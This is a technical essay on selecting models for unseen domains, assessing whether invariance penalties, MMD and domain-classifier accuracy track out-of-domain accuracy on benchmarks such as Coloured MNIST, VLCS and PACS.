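With 5,000 examples or fewer, IRM was hardly better than ERM. The penalty's weight was chosen by validation on source data, but only from values of 10,000 or more, so validation could not reduce IRM to ERM. Checking a finished model takes less data than training one. With roughly 150 to 250 held-out examples per environment, the colour-only model's derivative would typically be two standard errors from zero.

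So the first premise is reasonable if the penalty is measured on enough held-out data, except for the constant predictors and other special cases whose true penalty is zero.

### A shortcut that never varies

Coloured MNIST can be changed so that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training environments, and still 10% of the time in the unseen domain. The colour-only model then does best with a logit of 2.20, which makes it 90% confident. Since it is right 90% of the time in each training environment, its penalty is zero.

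| Model | Accuracy in each training environment | Cross-entropy in training | IRMv1 and V-REx penalties | Best domain classifier, within a class | Accuracy in unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 0.56 | 0 | 50% | 75% |
| Colour only | 90% | 0.33 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Shape and colour | 90% | 0.28 | 0 | 50% | 10% |

The two environments now have the same distribution, so comparing them cannot reveal a shortcut, regardless of the statistic used or the number of examples. A developer who chooses the model with the lowest loss among those with zero penalty will therefore choose the one in the last row.

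This can happen even when the environments look different. If one contained thick digits and the other thin ones, a domain classifier could easily tell them apart, but the colour-only model would still have a penalty of zero. A shortcut that varies only slightly is almost as hard to detect. If colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 89% in the other, the developer would need about 15,000 held-out examples per environment to put the derivative two standard errors from zero.

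The second premise holds only if every representation whose relation to the label will change in the unseen domain already has a different relation to the label in at least two training environments. This includes representations that combine features, which is why Rosenfeld and colleagues require more training environments than environmental features.

Environments can also be too different. Ahuja and colleagues give the example of photographs and sketches of birds. If a representation puts all the photographs in one region of feature space and all the sketches in another, the two environments share no feature values at which they could be compared. A flexible head can then learn a separate rule for each region and be optimal in both.

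### When invariance carries over

The strongest defence of the second premise is limited to domains that are likely to occur. Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, assume that the training environments and the new one are independent draws from a single distribution over environments. If an environment that would expose a false invariance is so rare that it never appears in training, it is also unlikely to be the next domain. Ordinary learning theory uses the same reasoning to predict performance on new examples from performance on old ones.

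Their theorem covers linear causal models with n input variables, in which the environments change anything except how the label depends on its direct causes. With on the order of

$$\frac{n^4 + \log(1/\delta)}{\delta'}$$

training environments, a representation that is approximately invariant in all of them will, with probability at least 1 - δ, also be approximately invariant in a new one, except for a share δ′ of new environments. For ten variables and a δ′ of 10%, that is on the order of 100,000 environments. Stronger assumptions reduce the number. Parulekar and colleagues note that earlier results need on the order of n² environments if these differ from one another in sufficiently varied ways, and only two if the data distribution depends on the environment through a suitably smooth (analytic) function and the developer has infinite data.

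The theorem gives a sufficient number of training environments, but far fewer worked in a simulation by Parulekar and colleagues. The simulation used a small linear model and 3 to 20 training environments of 200,000 examples each. Most of the feature sets that were approximately invariant in training stayed so in a large share of 100 new environments. The share was lower when the new environments came from a different distribution, in which the signs of the causal effects flipped at random.

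However, leave-one-domain-out validation makes the same assumption and directly estimates accuracy in a new environment. A developer who accepts the assumption therefore needs another reason to prefer an invariance criterion, such as having to choose among networks that are already trained.

Without that assumption, unlimited training data can leave the question open. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate this with a regression problem loosely based on skin cancer. The label is the sum of two causes and some noise, and each of two symptoms is the label plus noise, with all noise variances equal to 1. The two training environments differ only in the mean of the first cause. In the unseen domain, both causes and the first symptom shift by an amount t, while the second symptom's relation to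 the label stays the same. The squared errors below follow from these equations:

| Features used | Penalty in training | Training error | Unseen error, t = 1 | Unseen error, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes, both symptoms | 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Both causes, second symptom | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First cause only | 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |

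All four models are invariant across the training environments, but only those in the second and third rows remain invariant in the unseen domain. A model that uses only a true cause of the label can still fail, because its predictions depend on the mean of the cause it leaves out.

Kostin and colleagues then show that choosing between two linear models whose errors in the unseen domain differ by Δ requires a number of labelled examples from that domain proportional to 1/Δ. With fewer, no selection procedure can reliably avoid the worse model, even with infinite data from the training environments. The paper also gives a procedure that needs only about this many examples when the better model is close to the best possible one and a minimum sample size is met. In domain generalization the developer has no such examples, so they have to choose using knowledge of which relations can shift.

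### Invariance and accuracy

In the skin cancer example, the model with all four features has the lowest error when t = 1, although it isn't invariant in the unseen domain. For any shift below about 1.22, it has a lower error than the two models that are invariant there. So an invariant model isn't necessarily the most accurate one in a particular domain.

The strongest argument for an invariant model concerns its worst-case error across domains. Ahuja and colleagues assume that certain features predict the label equally well in every possible environment, and that in at least one environment the other inputs add no information. In that environment, no model can do better than the best predictor based on the stable features. This predictor has the same squared error in every environment, so no other model has a lower worst-case error. On Coloured MNIST, the corresponding environment is one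 where colour agrees with the label half the time, so the shape-only model's 75% accuracy is the highest worst-case accuracy any model can achieve.

For MMD and domain classifiers, the usual justification is a bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let S be the source data, T the unseen domain, and H the set of available classifiers, such as all linear heads on a given representation. For every h in H,

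$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \frac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The term $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the *source error*, which source validation estimates. The second term is half the *divergence*, the largest difference between S and T in how often two classifiers from H disagree:

$$\frac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = \sup_{h,h' \in H}\left|P_S(h \ne h') - P_T(h \ne h')\right|.$$

The last term, λ, is the *best joint error*, the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single classifier in H can achieve:

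$$\lambda = \min_{h^* \in H}\left[\varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*)\right].$$

The proof compares h with this best joint classifier, h\*. Wherever h is wrong in the unseen domain, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there exceeds their rate in the source data by at most half the divergence. In the source data, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. The error of h in the unseen domain is therefore at most its source error, plus half the divergence, plus the errors of h\* in both domains.

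Ben-David and colleagues add a term to the bound when they estimate the divergence from samples. For a linear head on 2,048 features and 10,000 examples from each domain, that term alone is about 8, although an error rate can't exceed 1. So the bound can show which quantities matter, but it doesn't give realistic error rates for networks of this size.

On the original Coloured MNIST, with the two training environments pooled as the source, every term is easy to calculate:

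| Representation | Source error | Half the divergence | Best joint error λ | Bound | Actual error in unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 25% | 0 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Colour only | 15% | 0 | 95% | 110% | 90% |
| Constant | 50% | 0 | 100% | 150% | 50% |

The colour-only representation has a high λ because the best colour rule in one domain is the worst in the other. Without λ, the colour-only model would look best. But calculating λ requires labels from the unseen domain, and a developer with enough of those could measure each candidate's error directly. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small when domain adaptation is worth trying, but this assumption about the problem can fail for a particular representation, as Zhao and colleagues' example with swapped classes shows.

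Even when every term is known, the bound ranks the colour-only model above the constant one, whose actual error is 40 points lower. A model's error can be far below its upper bound, so bounds of 30% and 40% are compatible with actual errors of 30% and 10%. The bound ranks models reliably only if the gap between bound and actual error is similar for all of them, and the proof doesn't ensure this. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* found that networks can generalize well even when a classifier can tell source and target features apart.

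### Divergence among the training environments

Ben-David and colleagues' bound includes the divergence between the source data and the unseen domain, but a developer choosing a model can measure only the divergences among training environments. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that the bound is a reason to align the source with the target.

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, offer the strongest attempt to close this gap. They consider all mixtures of the training environments, such as 30% of one and 70% of another, and take the mixture closest to the unseen domain. If $\pi_i$ is the share of environment i in that mixture and $R_i(h)$ is the model's error there, its error in the unseen domain satisfies

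$$R_U(h) \le \sum_i \pi_i R_i(h) + \gamma + \epsilon + \text{difference in labelling}.$$

Here γ is the distance from the unseen domain to the closest mixture, and ε is the largest divergence between any two training environments. The last term is zero if the same input always has the same label. A developer can estimate ε with domain classifiers, so this looks like a direct reason to prefer models with low domain-classifier accuracy. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) still uses the same construction.

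But ε is unnecessary in the case where the bound is most convincing, when the unseen domain is a mixture of the training environments and the labelling is the same everywhere. Albuquerque and colleagues bound the error in this case by the weighted average of the training errors plus ε, although the actual error is exactly that weighted average. If a model's error rates in three training environments are 10%, 12% and 20%, its error in any mixture of them is between 10% and 20%, however accurately a classifier distinguishes the environments. The held-out error in the worst training environment is therefore already a valid bound.

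When the unseen domain isn't a mixture of the training environments, γ matters, but the developer can't measure it without data from that domain. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey, describes methods that align features "in the hope" of reducing γ. Aligning the training environments can also narrow the range of domains that their mixtures cover. If their features all have the same distribution, every mixture has that distribution, and γ is zero only if the unseen domain matches it exactly. Albuquerque and colleagues recommend collecting varied training environments, because a new domain is then more likely to lie among their mixtures. This is good advice, but it doesn't help a developer choose between models trained on the same environments.

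A low discrepancy between the training environments could still be indirect evidence that γ is small. If three training environments and the unseen domain were drawn independently from one distribution, and the developer had fixed the representation in advance, the unseen domain would have only a one in four chance of being the farthest from the others. In practice, the chance is higher because training has fitted the representation to the three training environments and not to the unseen domain.

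### Conditions under which the argument works

For the invariance penalty to work, the candidate pool must contain an informative model that relies only on stable features, which isn't guaranteed. In Kostin and colleagues' experiment with gene expression data, none of the feature sets passed a standard test of invariance across the training environments. They link this result to many unobserved common causes. The developer also needs enough held-out examples to distinguish the penalties of good and bad candidates, and a minimum accuracy to exclude uninformative models.

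Next, every relation that will change in the unseen domain must already vary among the training environments, unless the developer has many environments from the same distribution as the unseen domain or knows some limit on how much more a feature can vary there than it did in training. The training data must also cover the values that the stable features take in the unseen domain, because a network may have learned the wrong rule for values absent from training. Finally, the shift must be large enough that the benefit of stability outweighs the accuracy the unstable features would have added.

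The original Coloured MNIST meets all these conditions by design. Colour varies between the training environments but shape doesn't, the digits all come from the same collection, and the reversal of colour is severe. With a few hundred held-out examples per environment, a developer could usually reject the colour-only model and keep the shape-only one. For photographs from three camera locations, the developer would have to know which features could change at a fourth location, and whether they already differ among the first three.

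For MMD and domain-classifier accuracy, the argument requires that the same features indicate the same label in the unseen domain as in the training environments, and that the unseen domain's feature distribution is close to some mixture of theirs. If both hold, the model's error in the unseen domain is close to an average of its errors in the training environments, which source validation already measures.

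## How invariance penalties have tracked accuracy on unseen domains

The 2024 survey by Yu and colleagues lists the IRM penalty as one way to evaluate a model. A few experiments have compared measured penalties with accuracy in other domains. The model with the lowest penalty is sometimes the worst one, especially when the candidates come from different algorithms. Most of the favourable results concern other measures of invariance, or training with the penalty rather than using it to choose a model.

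### Four algorithms on VLCS

Ye and colleagues made the most direct comparison in their experiments on VLCS. They held out each of the four photograph collections in turn and trained ERM, Mixup, group DRO and IRM 12 times each on the other three, with DomainBed's default hyperparameters. The table gives the average IRMv1 penalty in units of 0.0001, followed by the average accuracy on the worst of the four collections:

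| Held-out collection | ERM | Mixup | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 1.78; 72.5% | 75.4; 72.9% | 9.42; 70.6% | 2.59; 38.6% |
| LabelMe | 1.48; 61.5% | 57.7; 62.1% | 2.13; 61.6% | 0.96; 38.8% |
| SUN09 | 1.43; 62.8% | 65.5; 63.9% | 2.60; 60.2% | 0; 31.3% |
| VOC2007 | 1.63; 65.6% | 48.3; 63.8% | 1.94; 62.4% | 2.71; 39.5% |

The worst collection can be one of the training environments. With Caltech101 held out, for example, IRM did worst on SUN09.

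With SUN09 held out, IRM had an average penalty of zero and half the accuracy of ERM. Choosing the algorithm with the lowest penalty would pick IRM in two of the four settings and ERM in the other two. Spearman's rho between penalty and accuracy, calculated from these averages, is +0.4, +1.0, +0.8 and -0.4 from top to bottom. A useful criterion would have a rho near -1. Four algorithms are too few for any one of these values to mean much, but three have the wrong sign and remain positive without IRM.

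Source validation would have done better, because in every setting the algorithm with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments also had the highest worst-collection accuracy. ERM and Mixup were often too close to separate reliably, but IRM would have been easy to reject. With SUN09 held out, IRM averaged 45.1% on the training environments' validation data, compared with 83.3% for ERM.

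Ye and colleagues blame IRM's low accuracy on unsuitable hyperparameters, and a later result supports them. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, also held out SUN09 and got 58.4% with IRMv1 at a penalty weight of 1 and 57.7% with ERM. The table is therefore weak evidence of how accurate IRM can be, but it is still a fair test of the penalty as a selection criterion, because hyperparameter searches produce badly tuned models and the criterion has to reject them. A network trained with too much weight on the penalty can approach a constant output, which has zero penalty.

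### Two objections to selecting by the penalty

Ye and colleagues argue against using the penalty to choose hyperparameters for a method that trains on it. A larger penalty weight usually leads to a smaller penalty, so picking the model with the smallest penalty tends to pick the one with the largest weight, regardless of the effect on accuracy.

This is too strong as a general rule. ERM minimizes cross-entropy on the training data, and developers routinely choose its hyperparameters by cross-entropy on held-out data. That works because a model can get low cross-entropy on new examples only if its predictions are informative. A model with uninformative predictions can still get a low invariance penalty, so computing the penalty on held-out data doesn't by itself fix the problem.

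Ye and colleagues also object that the penalty is biased between algorithms. Mixup's penalty was 30 to 46 times ERM's, but their accuracies were within two points of each other in every setting. A plausible explanation, which Ye and colleagues did not test, is that Mixup is underconfident on ordinary images from every environment because its blended labels discourage confident predictions. Temperature scaling would remove much of this kind of error.

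### How the head responds to each environment

The index that Ye and colleagues propose instead also starts from the gradient of each environment's loss, but it uses the gradient for every weight in the head, where IRMv1 uses a single multiplier. Let γ be the head's weights and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective with respect to them. If training gave slightly more weight to environment e, with the representation fixed, the head would move in the direction

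$$\text{IF}_e = -H^{-1}\nabla_\gamma R_e(f).$$

This is the *influence function* of the environment, and the index measures how much it varies between environments:

$$V = \ln \left\| \text{Cov}_e(\text{IF}_e) \right\|_2,$$

where the norm is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Any gradient that all environments share drops out of the covariance, so a model that is equally overconfident everywhere isn't marked down for the shared error, as it would be by IRMv1.

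On VLCS, the index's rho with accuracy was -0.8, -0.4, -0.8 and -1.0 in the same four settings. ERM always had the lowest index, and it was at most 1.2 points less accurate than the best algorithm. The index clearly did better than the penalty, but source validation did slightly better still.

The raw index also depends on the size of the features. Multiplying the features by c and dividing the head's weights by c leaves every prediction unchanged, but it multiplies the gradients by c and H by c². The influence functions therefore shrink by a factor of c, and the index falls by 2 ln c, or 4.6 when c is 10. IRM's index on VLCS was 4.9 to 6.1 above ERM's, and features 12 to 22 times smaller would be enough to produce that gap. Some of the index's success in rejecting IRM may therefore come from shrunken features. Comparing the index with its shuffled value avoids this problem, because rescaling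 changes both by the same amount.

The index looks more useful on Coloured MNIST, where source validation fails. Ye and colleagues ran one experiment with two training environments and another with five. In each, they trained IRM and V-REx with five penalty weights from 0 to 1,000, making 400 networks for each weight. The Pearson correlation between the index and accuracy in the worst possible colour environment was about -0.97 and -0.98 for V-REx, and -0.84 and -0.95 for IRM. All the networks had good accuracy in the domains available for validation, so the index was adding information. But the networks differed mainly in their penalty weight, and a larger weight was known to help on this problem, so the correlations are weaker evidence about networks that differ in other ways. IRM's results were also slightly unstable at large weights, because H was sometimes nearly impossible to invert.

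In a related test, Ye and colleagues trained on environments where colour disagreed with the label 0% and 10% of the time, and validated on one where it disagreed 30% of the time. Validation accuracy was highest with a penalty weight of 50, but networks trained with that weight did worse than random guessing in the worst environment. They therefore recommend looking for both a low index and high accuracy, and *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) later proposed a similar selection rule.

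### True and estimated dependence on the environment

Ye and colleagues also tried *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the environment helps someone predict the label when they already know the model's prediction:

$$I(e; Y \mid \hat Y) = H(Y \mid \hat Y) - H(Y \mid \hat Y, e).$$

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is zero if a given prediction corresponds to the same label frequencies in every environment, which is close to the original definition of invariance. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the value, so overconfidence cannot distort it.

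They tested it on Coloured MNIST, with 50 networks for each of four penalty weights from 0 to 1,000. The problem is simple enough to calculate the true value, and they also estimated it with CCIT, an existing test of conditional independence. These are the correlations with accuracy in the worst environment:

| Training method | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | -0.992 | -0.077 |
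| IRM | -0.986 | -0.119 |

The true value ranked these networks almost perfectly, while the estimate was nearly useless. A poor correlation between an estimated invariance measure and accuracy is therefore weak evidence against invariance itself, although someone choosing a model has only the estimate to use.

The quantity is hard to estimate because it is small even for a bad model. In the standard training environments, a colour-only model has a value of about 0.010, and the largest possible value for two balanced classes is 0.69. One way to estimate it is to sort the predictions into ten groups by confidence and count the labels in each group. With 1,000 examples in total, this estimate is too high by about 0.005 on average for a perfectly invariant model, which is half the colour-only model's true value. With 20,000 examples the bias falls to 0.00025, so counting could work well on a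 problem as simple as this one. Other estimators may also do better than CCIT did in this experiment. CCIT may have done badly partly because it is designed to detect whether any dependence exists, and its output need not rise with the amount of dependence.

### Similar penalties, different accuracy

Small differences in penalty haven't reliably predicted accuracy even among algorithms related to IRMv1, which should be easier to compare. Yoshida and Slavakis prove a bound that helps explain why. If a network's total loss over the training environments is δ, the penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L is the fastest rate at which the derivative in IRMv1 changes with the multiplier. The bound holds because changing the multiplier by 1/L times the derivative lowers the environment's loss by at least the penalty divided by 2L, and the loss cannot fall below zero.

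A network with a low enough training loss must therefore have a low penalty, whichever features it uses. For cross-entropy, L is at most a quarter of the average squared logit. If a network fits every example from two training environments with a logit of size 10, its penalty is at most about 0.0045, which is below the colour-only model's penalty of 0.0075.

Yoshida and Slavakis then modify the penalty to make it harder to satisfy by overfitting. They square the derivative for each example before averaging, where IRMv1 averages first. Their *variance version* adds a term for how much the result varies between environments, and their *min-max version* puts extra weight on the environment where it is highest. They applied both to IRMv1 and to two of its relatives, Bayesian IRM and BLOC-IRM, and trained a ResNet-18 image network on Coloured MNIST three times with each. Average accuracy in the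 unseen domain was:

| Method | Original | Variance version | Min-max version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 68.1% | 66.8% |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| BLOC-IRM | 67.2% | 67.0% | 67.9% |

The original IRMv1 had both the lowest penalty and the lowest accuracy of the three versions. Its penalty was close to zero over the last 50 passes through the training data, while those of the two modified versions stayed higher. The variants of Bayesian IRM and BLOC-IRM within each row of the table had similar values of the new per-example penalty but performed differently in the unseen domain.

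The differences in accuracy are modest, at most 3.4 points in any row, and those for BLOC-IRM are within the variation between runs. Training with any of these penalties greatly improved on ERM's 30.9%, so the measured values failed only to rank methods that had all largely stopped relying on colour. The relation isn't always unfavourable, since the variance version of IRMv1 combined a consistently low penalty with the best average accuracy in a comparison with other existing methods. The evidence is also limited because fifty points from the end of one training run are nearly repeated measurements of one model, and because Yoshida and Slavakis used labelled data from the unseen domain to select their Coloured MNIST models.

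Yoshida and Naganuma compared six methods on accuracy in the unseen domain and on the variance of calibration error across environments. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from the methods' averages, is -0.03 on rotated MNIST digits, -0.20 on PACS (a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and -0.52 on VLCS. All three correlations are negative, as they should be if lower variance goes with higher accuracy, but they are weak, perhaps partly because early stopping had kept the methods' accuracy similar. The variance also includes the unseen domain, so a developer could not compute it when choosing a model.

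### Less shortcut use and higher accuracy

A criterion can find models that rely less on a shortcut without finding the most accurate one. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) measured both shortcut reliance and accuracy in text classification. They compared ERM with IRMv1, training only a linear head on the frozen representation of DistilBERT, a small language model.

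The most favourable results come from unseen domains that reverse the shortcut. One set of experiments combined three tasks (rating the helpfulness of book reviews, sorting news articles by topic and identifying film genres) with three kinds of shortcut, created by inserting words into the texts or by choosing which texts to include. IRM was more accurate than ERM in the unseen domain in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It was less accurate on validation data from the training environments in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, so source validation would have chosen the model that did worse in the unseen domain every time. In a further test on short biographies, where gender predicted profession in training and pointed to the wrong profession in the unseen domain, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%.

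These results show that training with the penalty can work very well when a strong shortcut varies between the training environments and then reverses. They don't show that a developer could have found the right weight, since Grunenwald and colleagues chose a weight of 100 for the nine combinations partly because it did well in the unseen domains. When a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word, ERM beat every IRM weight in their search, at all four levels of label noise on all three tasks, although they describe IRM as consistently better.

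ActorCorr, a set of film reviews, shows the trade-off in more detail. In 5% of the training reviews, an actor's name replaces an existing one: usually Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The name matches the label every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. Each test review appears unchanged, with the matching name and with the misleading name. The *anti-correlated accuracy change* (ACAC) is the accuracy lost when the misleading name goes in, averaged over the two classes:

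$$\text{ACAC} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left(\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}^{(y)} - \text{Acc}_{\text{anti}}^{(y)}\right).$$

A value near zero is supposed to mean that the model ignores the names. In the table, the last column averages the sizes of the two class effects without their signs:

| Penalty weight | Accuracy, all test versions | ACAC | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews | Average size of effect |
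|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.739 | 0.186 | 0.221 | 0.151 | 0.186 |
| 10 | 0.745 | 0.146 | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.146 |
| 25 | 0.740 | 0.120 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| 50 | 0.732 | 0.082 | 0.134 | 0.031 | 0.082 |
| 75 | 0.726 | 0.061 | 0.124 | -0.001 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 0.704 | 0.049 | 0.148 | -0.051 | 0.100 |

Raising the weight from 10 to 100 cut ACAC from 0.146 to 0.049, but accuracy fell from 0.745 to 0.704. The last step, from 75 to 100, probably didn't reduce reliance on the names. At 100, Adam Sandler's name made the model more accurate on positive reviews, which partly cancelled the loss on negative ones. The average size of the effect rose from 0.063 to 0.100.

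Which model is better depends on the unseen domain. IRM with a penalty weight of 100 was more accurate than ERM on reviews with a misleading name (67.1% vs. 57.4%) but less accurate on reviews with a matching name (72.6% vs. 87.0%). Among reviews that contain one of these names, IRM is therefore more accurate only if the name misleads in more than about 60% of them. On unchanged reviews, ERM was 4.3 points more accurate. The best weight also depended on how common the names were in training. A weight of 10 gave the highest accuracy when 10% of the training reviews contained names, while weights of 25 and 50 tied for the highest when 25% did.

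The *penalty weight* is a setting the developer chooses before training, and the *measured penalty* is a property of the finished model. Grunenwald and colleagues report only the weight. A larger weight usually produces a smaller penalty, but two models trained with the same weight can have different penalties, and a model trained with ERM has a penalty even though its weight is zero. The sweep is therefore evidence about how strongly to train against a shortcut, but not about whether the measured penalties would have ranked these models correctly.

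*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) penalizes the discrepancy between environments within each class, and reports both the measured discrepancy and accuracy on the unseen domain. On PACS, the discrepancy fell as the penalty weight rose from 0 to 10. Accuracy was highest at a weight of 0.01 and collapsed at 10, where the discrepancy had almost disappeared, so choosing the model with the lowest discrepancy would have selected the weight-10 model.

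## How discrepancy and domain classifiers have tracked accuracy on unseen domains

*Discrepancy among training environments* compares the training environments with one another, and any developer can compute it. *Source-to-target discrepancy* compares them with the unseen domain, so it requires at least unlabelled data from that domain. The largest study of how discrepancy relates to accuracy measured only source-to-target discrepancy, so it is indirect evidence for developers who lack such data.

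### Source-to-target discrepancy in 12,000 networks

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, trained about 12,000 networks with ERM on PACS, VLCS and RotatedMNIST, a set of handwritten digits rotated by a different amount in each environment. For each combination of training environments, they drew 100 random hyperparameter settings and kept the network from the last training step. They computed their measures on half of the data from each unseen domain, without labels, and measured the network's error on the other half.

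The table gives Spearman's rho between each measure and that error, averaged over environments. *Source error* is the error on held-out data from the training environments, and *entropy* is high when a network spreads its confidence over many classes. For the domain classifiers, Vedantam and colleagues compared each training environment separately with the unseen domain and averaged the results.

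| Measure | Data needed from the unseen domain | Rho with error there |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of predictions in the unseen domain | Unlabelled | 0.734 |
| Source error | None | 0.712 |
| Gaussian MMD | Unlabelled | 0.283 |
| Domain classifier, accuracy on its own training data | Unlabelled | 0.151 |
| Domain classifier, accuracy on held-out data | Unlabelled | 0.105 |
| Mean-and-covariance discrepancy | Unlabelled | 0.100 |

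Source error predicted accuracy on unseen domains far better than any discrepancy did. If the values followed a normal distribution, its rho of 0.712 would mean that it identifies the more accurate of two randomly chosen networks about 76% of the time. Gaussian MMD would do so 60% of the time and the better of the two domain-classifier measures 55%, compared with 50% by chance.

Vedantam and colleagues label some of their measures "(train)", which, according to their algorithm, means that they score the classifier on the same examples it learned from. The classifier still separates training data from unlabelled data in the unseen domain. None of the discrepancies in their results compares one training environment with another.

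The table also doesn't show the direction of each relation. Vedantam and colleagues multiplied every measure by +1 or -1 to make its correlation with error positive, which they could only do after seeing the errors. For the path norm, a measure of the size of a network's weights, larger values went with lower error, the opposite of the usual direction. A developer has to decide in advance whether to prefer low or high values, so a rho of 0.1 in this table isn't evidence that lower values go with lower error. Gaussian MMD at least had the same direction on all three datasets. Vedantam and colleagues don't list the mean-and-covariance discrepancy among the measures with a reliable direction. They do list the domain classifier scored on its own training data, but the strength of its correlation varied widely between datasets.

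They also ranked networks by Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which adds the source error, the divergence and the best joint error λ. With all three terms, rho was 0.215 when the divergence came from a domain classifier and about 0.50 when it came from the disagreement between two heads. Much of this correlation came from λ, which requires labels from the unseen domain. Without λ, rho fell to 0.027 and about 0.15. The source error alone had a rho of 0.712, so adding a divergence with equal weight made the ranking much worse, presumably because the divergence varied more between networks and dominated the sum. A tight bound also didn't guarantee a good ranking. One version with λ was very tight on RotatedMNIST, but its rho there was 0.422, compared with 0.567 on VLCS.

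Measurement problems may explain part of the weakness. The disagreement estimates were noisy on RotatedMNIST, where resampling the data gave a standard deviation of a third to a half of the mean. The study also computed MMD from raw features, whose size probably differs between networks trained with different learning rates. Domain-classifier accuracy is less sensitive to scale and had much less sampling noise relative to its mean, but it still did worse than MMD. The networks' λ was generally small, so a single head could have performed well on both domains even where a domain classifier separated them easily.

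### Adding discrepancy to source error

A measure that ranks networks poorly by itself could still help to separate networks with similar source error. To test this, Vedantam and colleagues fitted regressions of the form

$$\text{predicted error} = \alpha \times \text{source error} + \beta \times \text{measure}$$

and ranked the networks by their predicted error. In the *joint* version, one α and one β apply to all datasets and environments. In the *stratified* version, each environment has its own α and β. The table includes the Jacobian norm, which measures how sharply a network's output changes with its input.

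| Measure added to source error | Rho, joint | Rho, stratified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| Gaussian MMD | 0.560 | 0.829 |
| Mean-and-covariance discrepancy | 0.733 | 0.808 |
| Domain classifier, accuracy on its own training data | 0.360 | 0.753 |
| Entropy in the unseen domain | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Jacobian norm in the unseen domain | 0.762 | 0.834 |

The joint regression resembles a rule that a developer could take from old benchmarks and apply to a new problem. Adding Gaussian MMD to source error made this rule considerably worse, and adding the domain classifier made it worse still. Adding the mean-and-covariance discrepancy raised rho slightly but reduced the share of the variance in error that the regression explained from 60.8% to 56.5%.

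An extra measure can do harm because the regression fits the level of error across all datasets, while rho measures the ranking within an environment. Suppose MMD and error are both much higher on one dataset than on another. The regression may then give MMD a large coefficient, say 40 percentage points of error per unit of MMD. If two networks from the same environment have source errors of 10% and 12% and MMDs of 0.5 and 0.4, their predicted errors with α = 1 are 30% and 28%. The rule therefore selects the second network, even if differences in MMD within that environment are unrelated to accuracy. Any fixed weight on MMD carries the same risk, including the one in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*.

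A developer can't reproduce the stratified results, which look much better, because finding β for an environment requires a set of networks whose errors in the unseen domain are already known. These regressions can also hardly do worse than source error, because β can be close to zero wherever the measure doesn't help. And β can be positive in one environment and negative in another, so a stratified rho of 0.829 doesn't mean that lower MMD is consistently better.

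Some of the gain may come from telling which unseen domains are harder, which doesn't help a developer choose a network for one particular domain. Networks trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees are more accurate on digits rotated by 15 degrees than on upright ones. A network's source error is the same in both cases, but its predictions are more confident at 15 degrees. Vedantam and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation for the success of entropy on RotatedMNIST, and MMD may have benefited in the same way.

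The abstract nevertheless lists MMD among the "good predictors" of generalization. That is fair in comparison with the domain-classifier measures, which had a rho of about 0.15 at best, or in the stratified regressions, where Gaussian MMD had the second-highest rho, after the Jacobian norm. It isn't fair for MMD used alone, or for Gaussian MMD in the joint rule. Vedantam and colleagues write that they wanted to find directions for new theory, not to supply a measure for practical use.

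The MMD results also depended on the training algorithm. When Vedantam and colleagues trained another 3,000 networks on VLCS with CORAL, most measures correlated with error about as they had for ERM, but the correlations changed for both kinds of MMD and for the Jacobian measures. This is expected, since CORAL acts directly on the quantities that MMD compares. The ERM results are therefore a poor guide when the candidate pool mixes ERM with alignment methods, as it does in many hyperparameter searches.

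### Invariant in training, wrong in the unseen domain

A correlation doesn't show why a model with a low discrepancy fails. Galstyan and colleagues approach this by splitting a model's error in the unseen domain into four parts. They keep its representation fixed and measure four error rates, each of which is usually at least as high as the one before. The percentages in this table are invented for illustration:

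| Head and where its error is measured | Error | Increase | Name of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own head, in the training environments | 2% | 2 | Training set underfitting |
| The best new head for the unseen domain, in that domain | 5% | 3 | Test set inseparability |
| The best single head for all the domains, in the unseen domain | 9% | 4 | Training-test misalignment |
| The model's own head, in the unseen domain | 30% | 21 | Classifier non-invariance |

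The increases add up to the error in the unseen domain. In this example, the best head for these features would have an error of 9%, and most of the actual error occurs because training produced the wrong head. Inseparability is more serious because no head can fix it.

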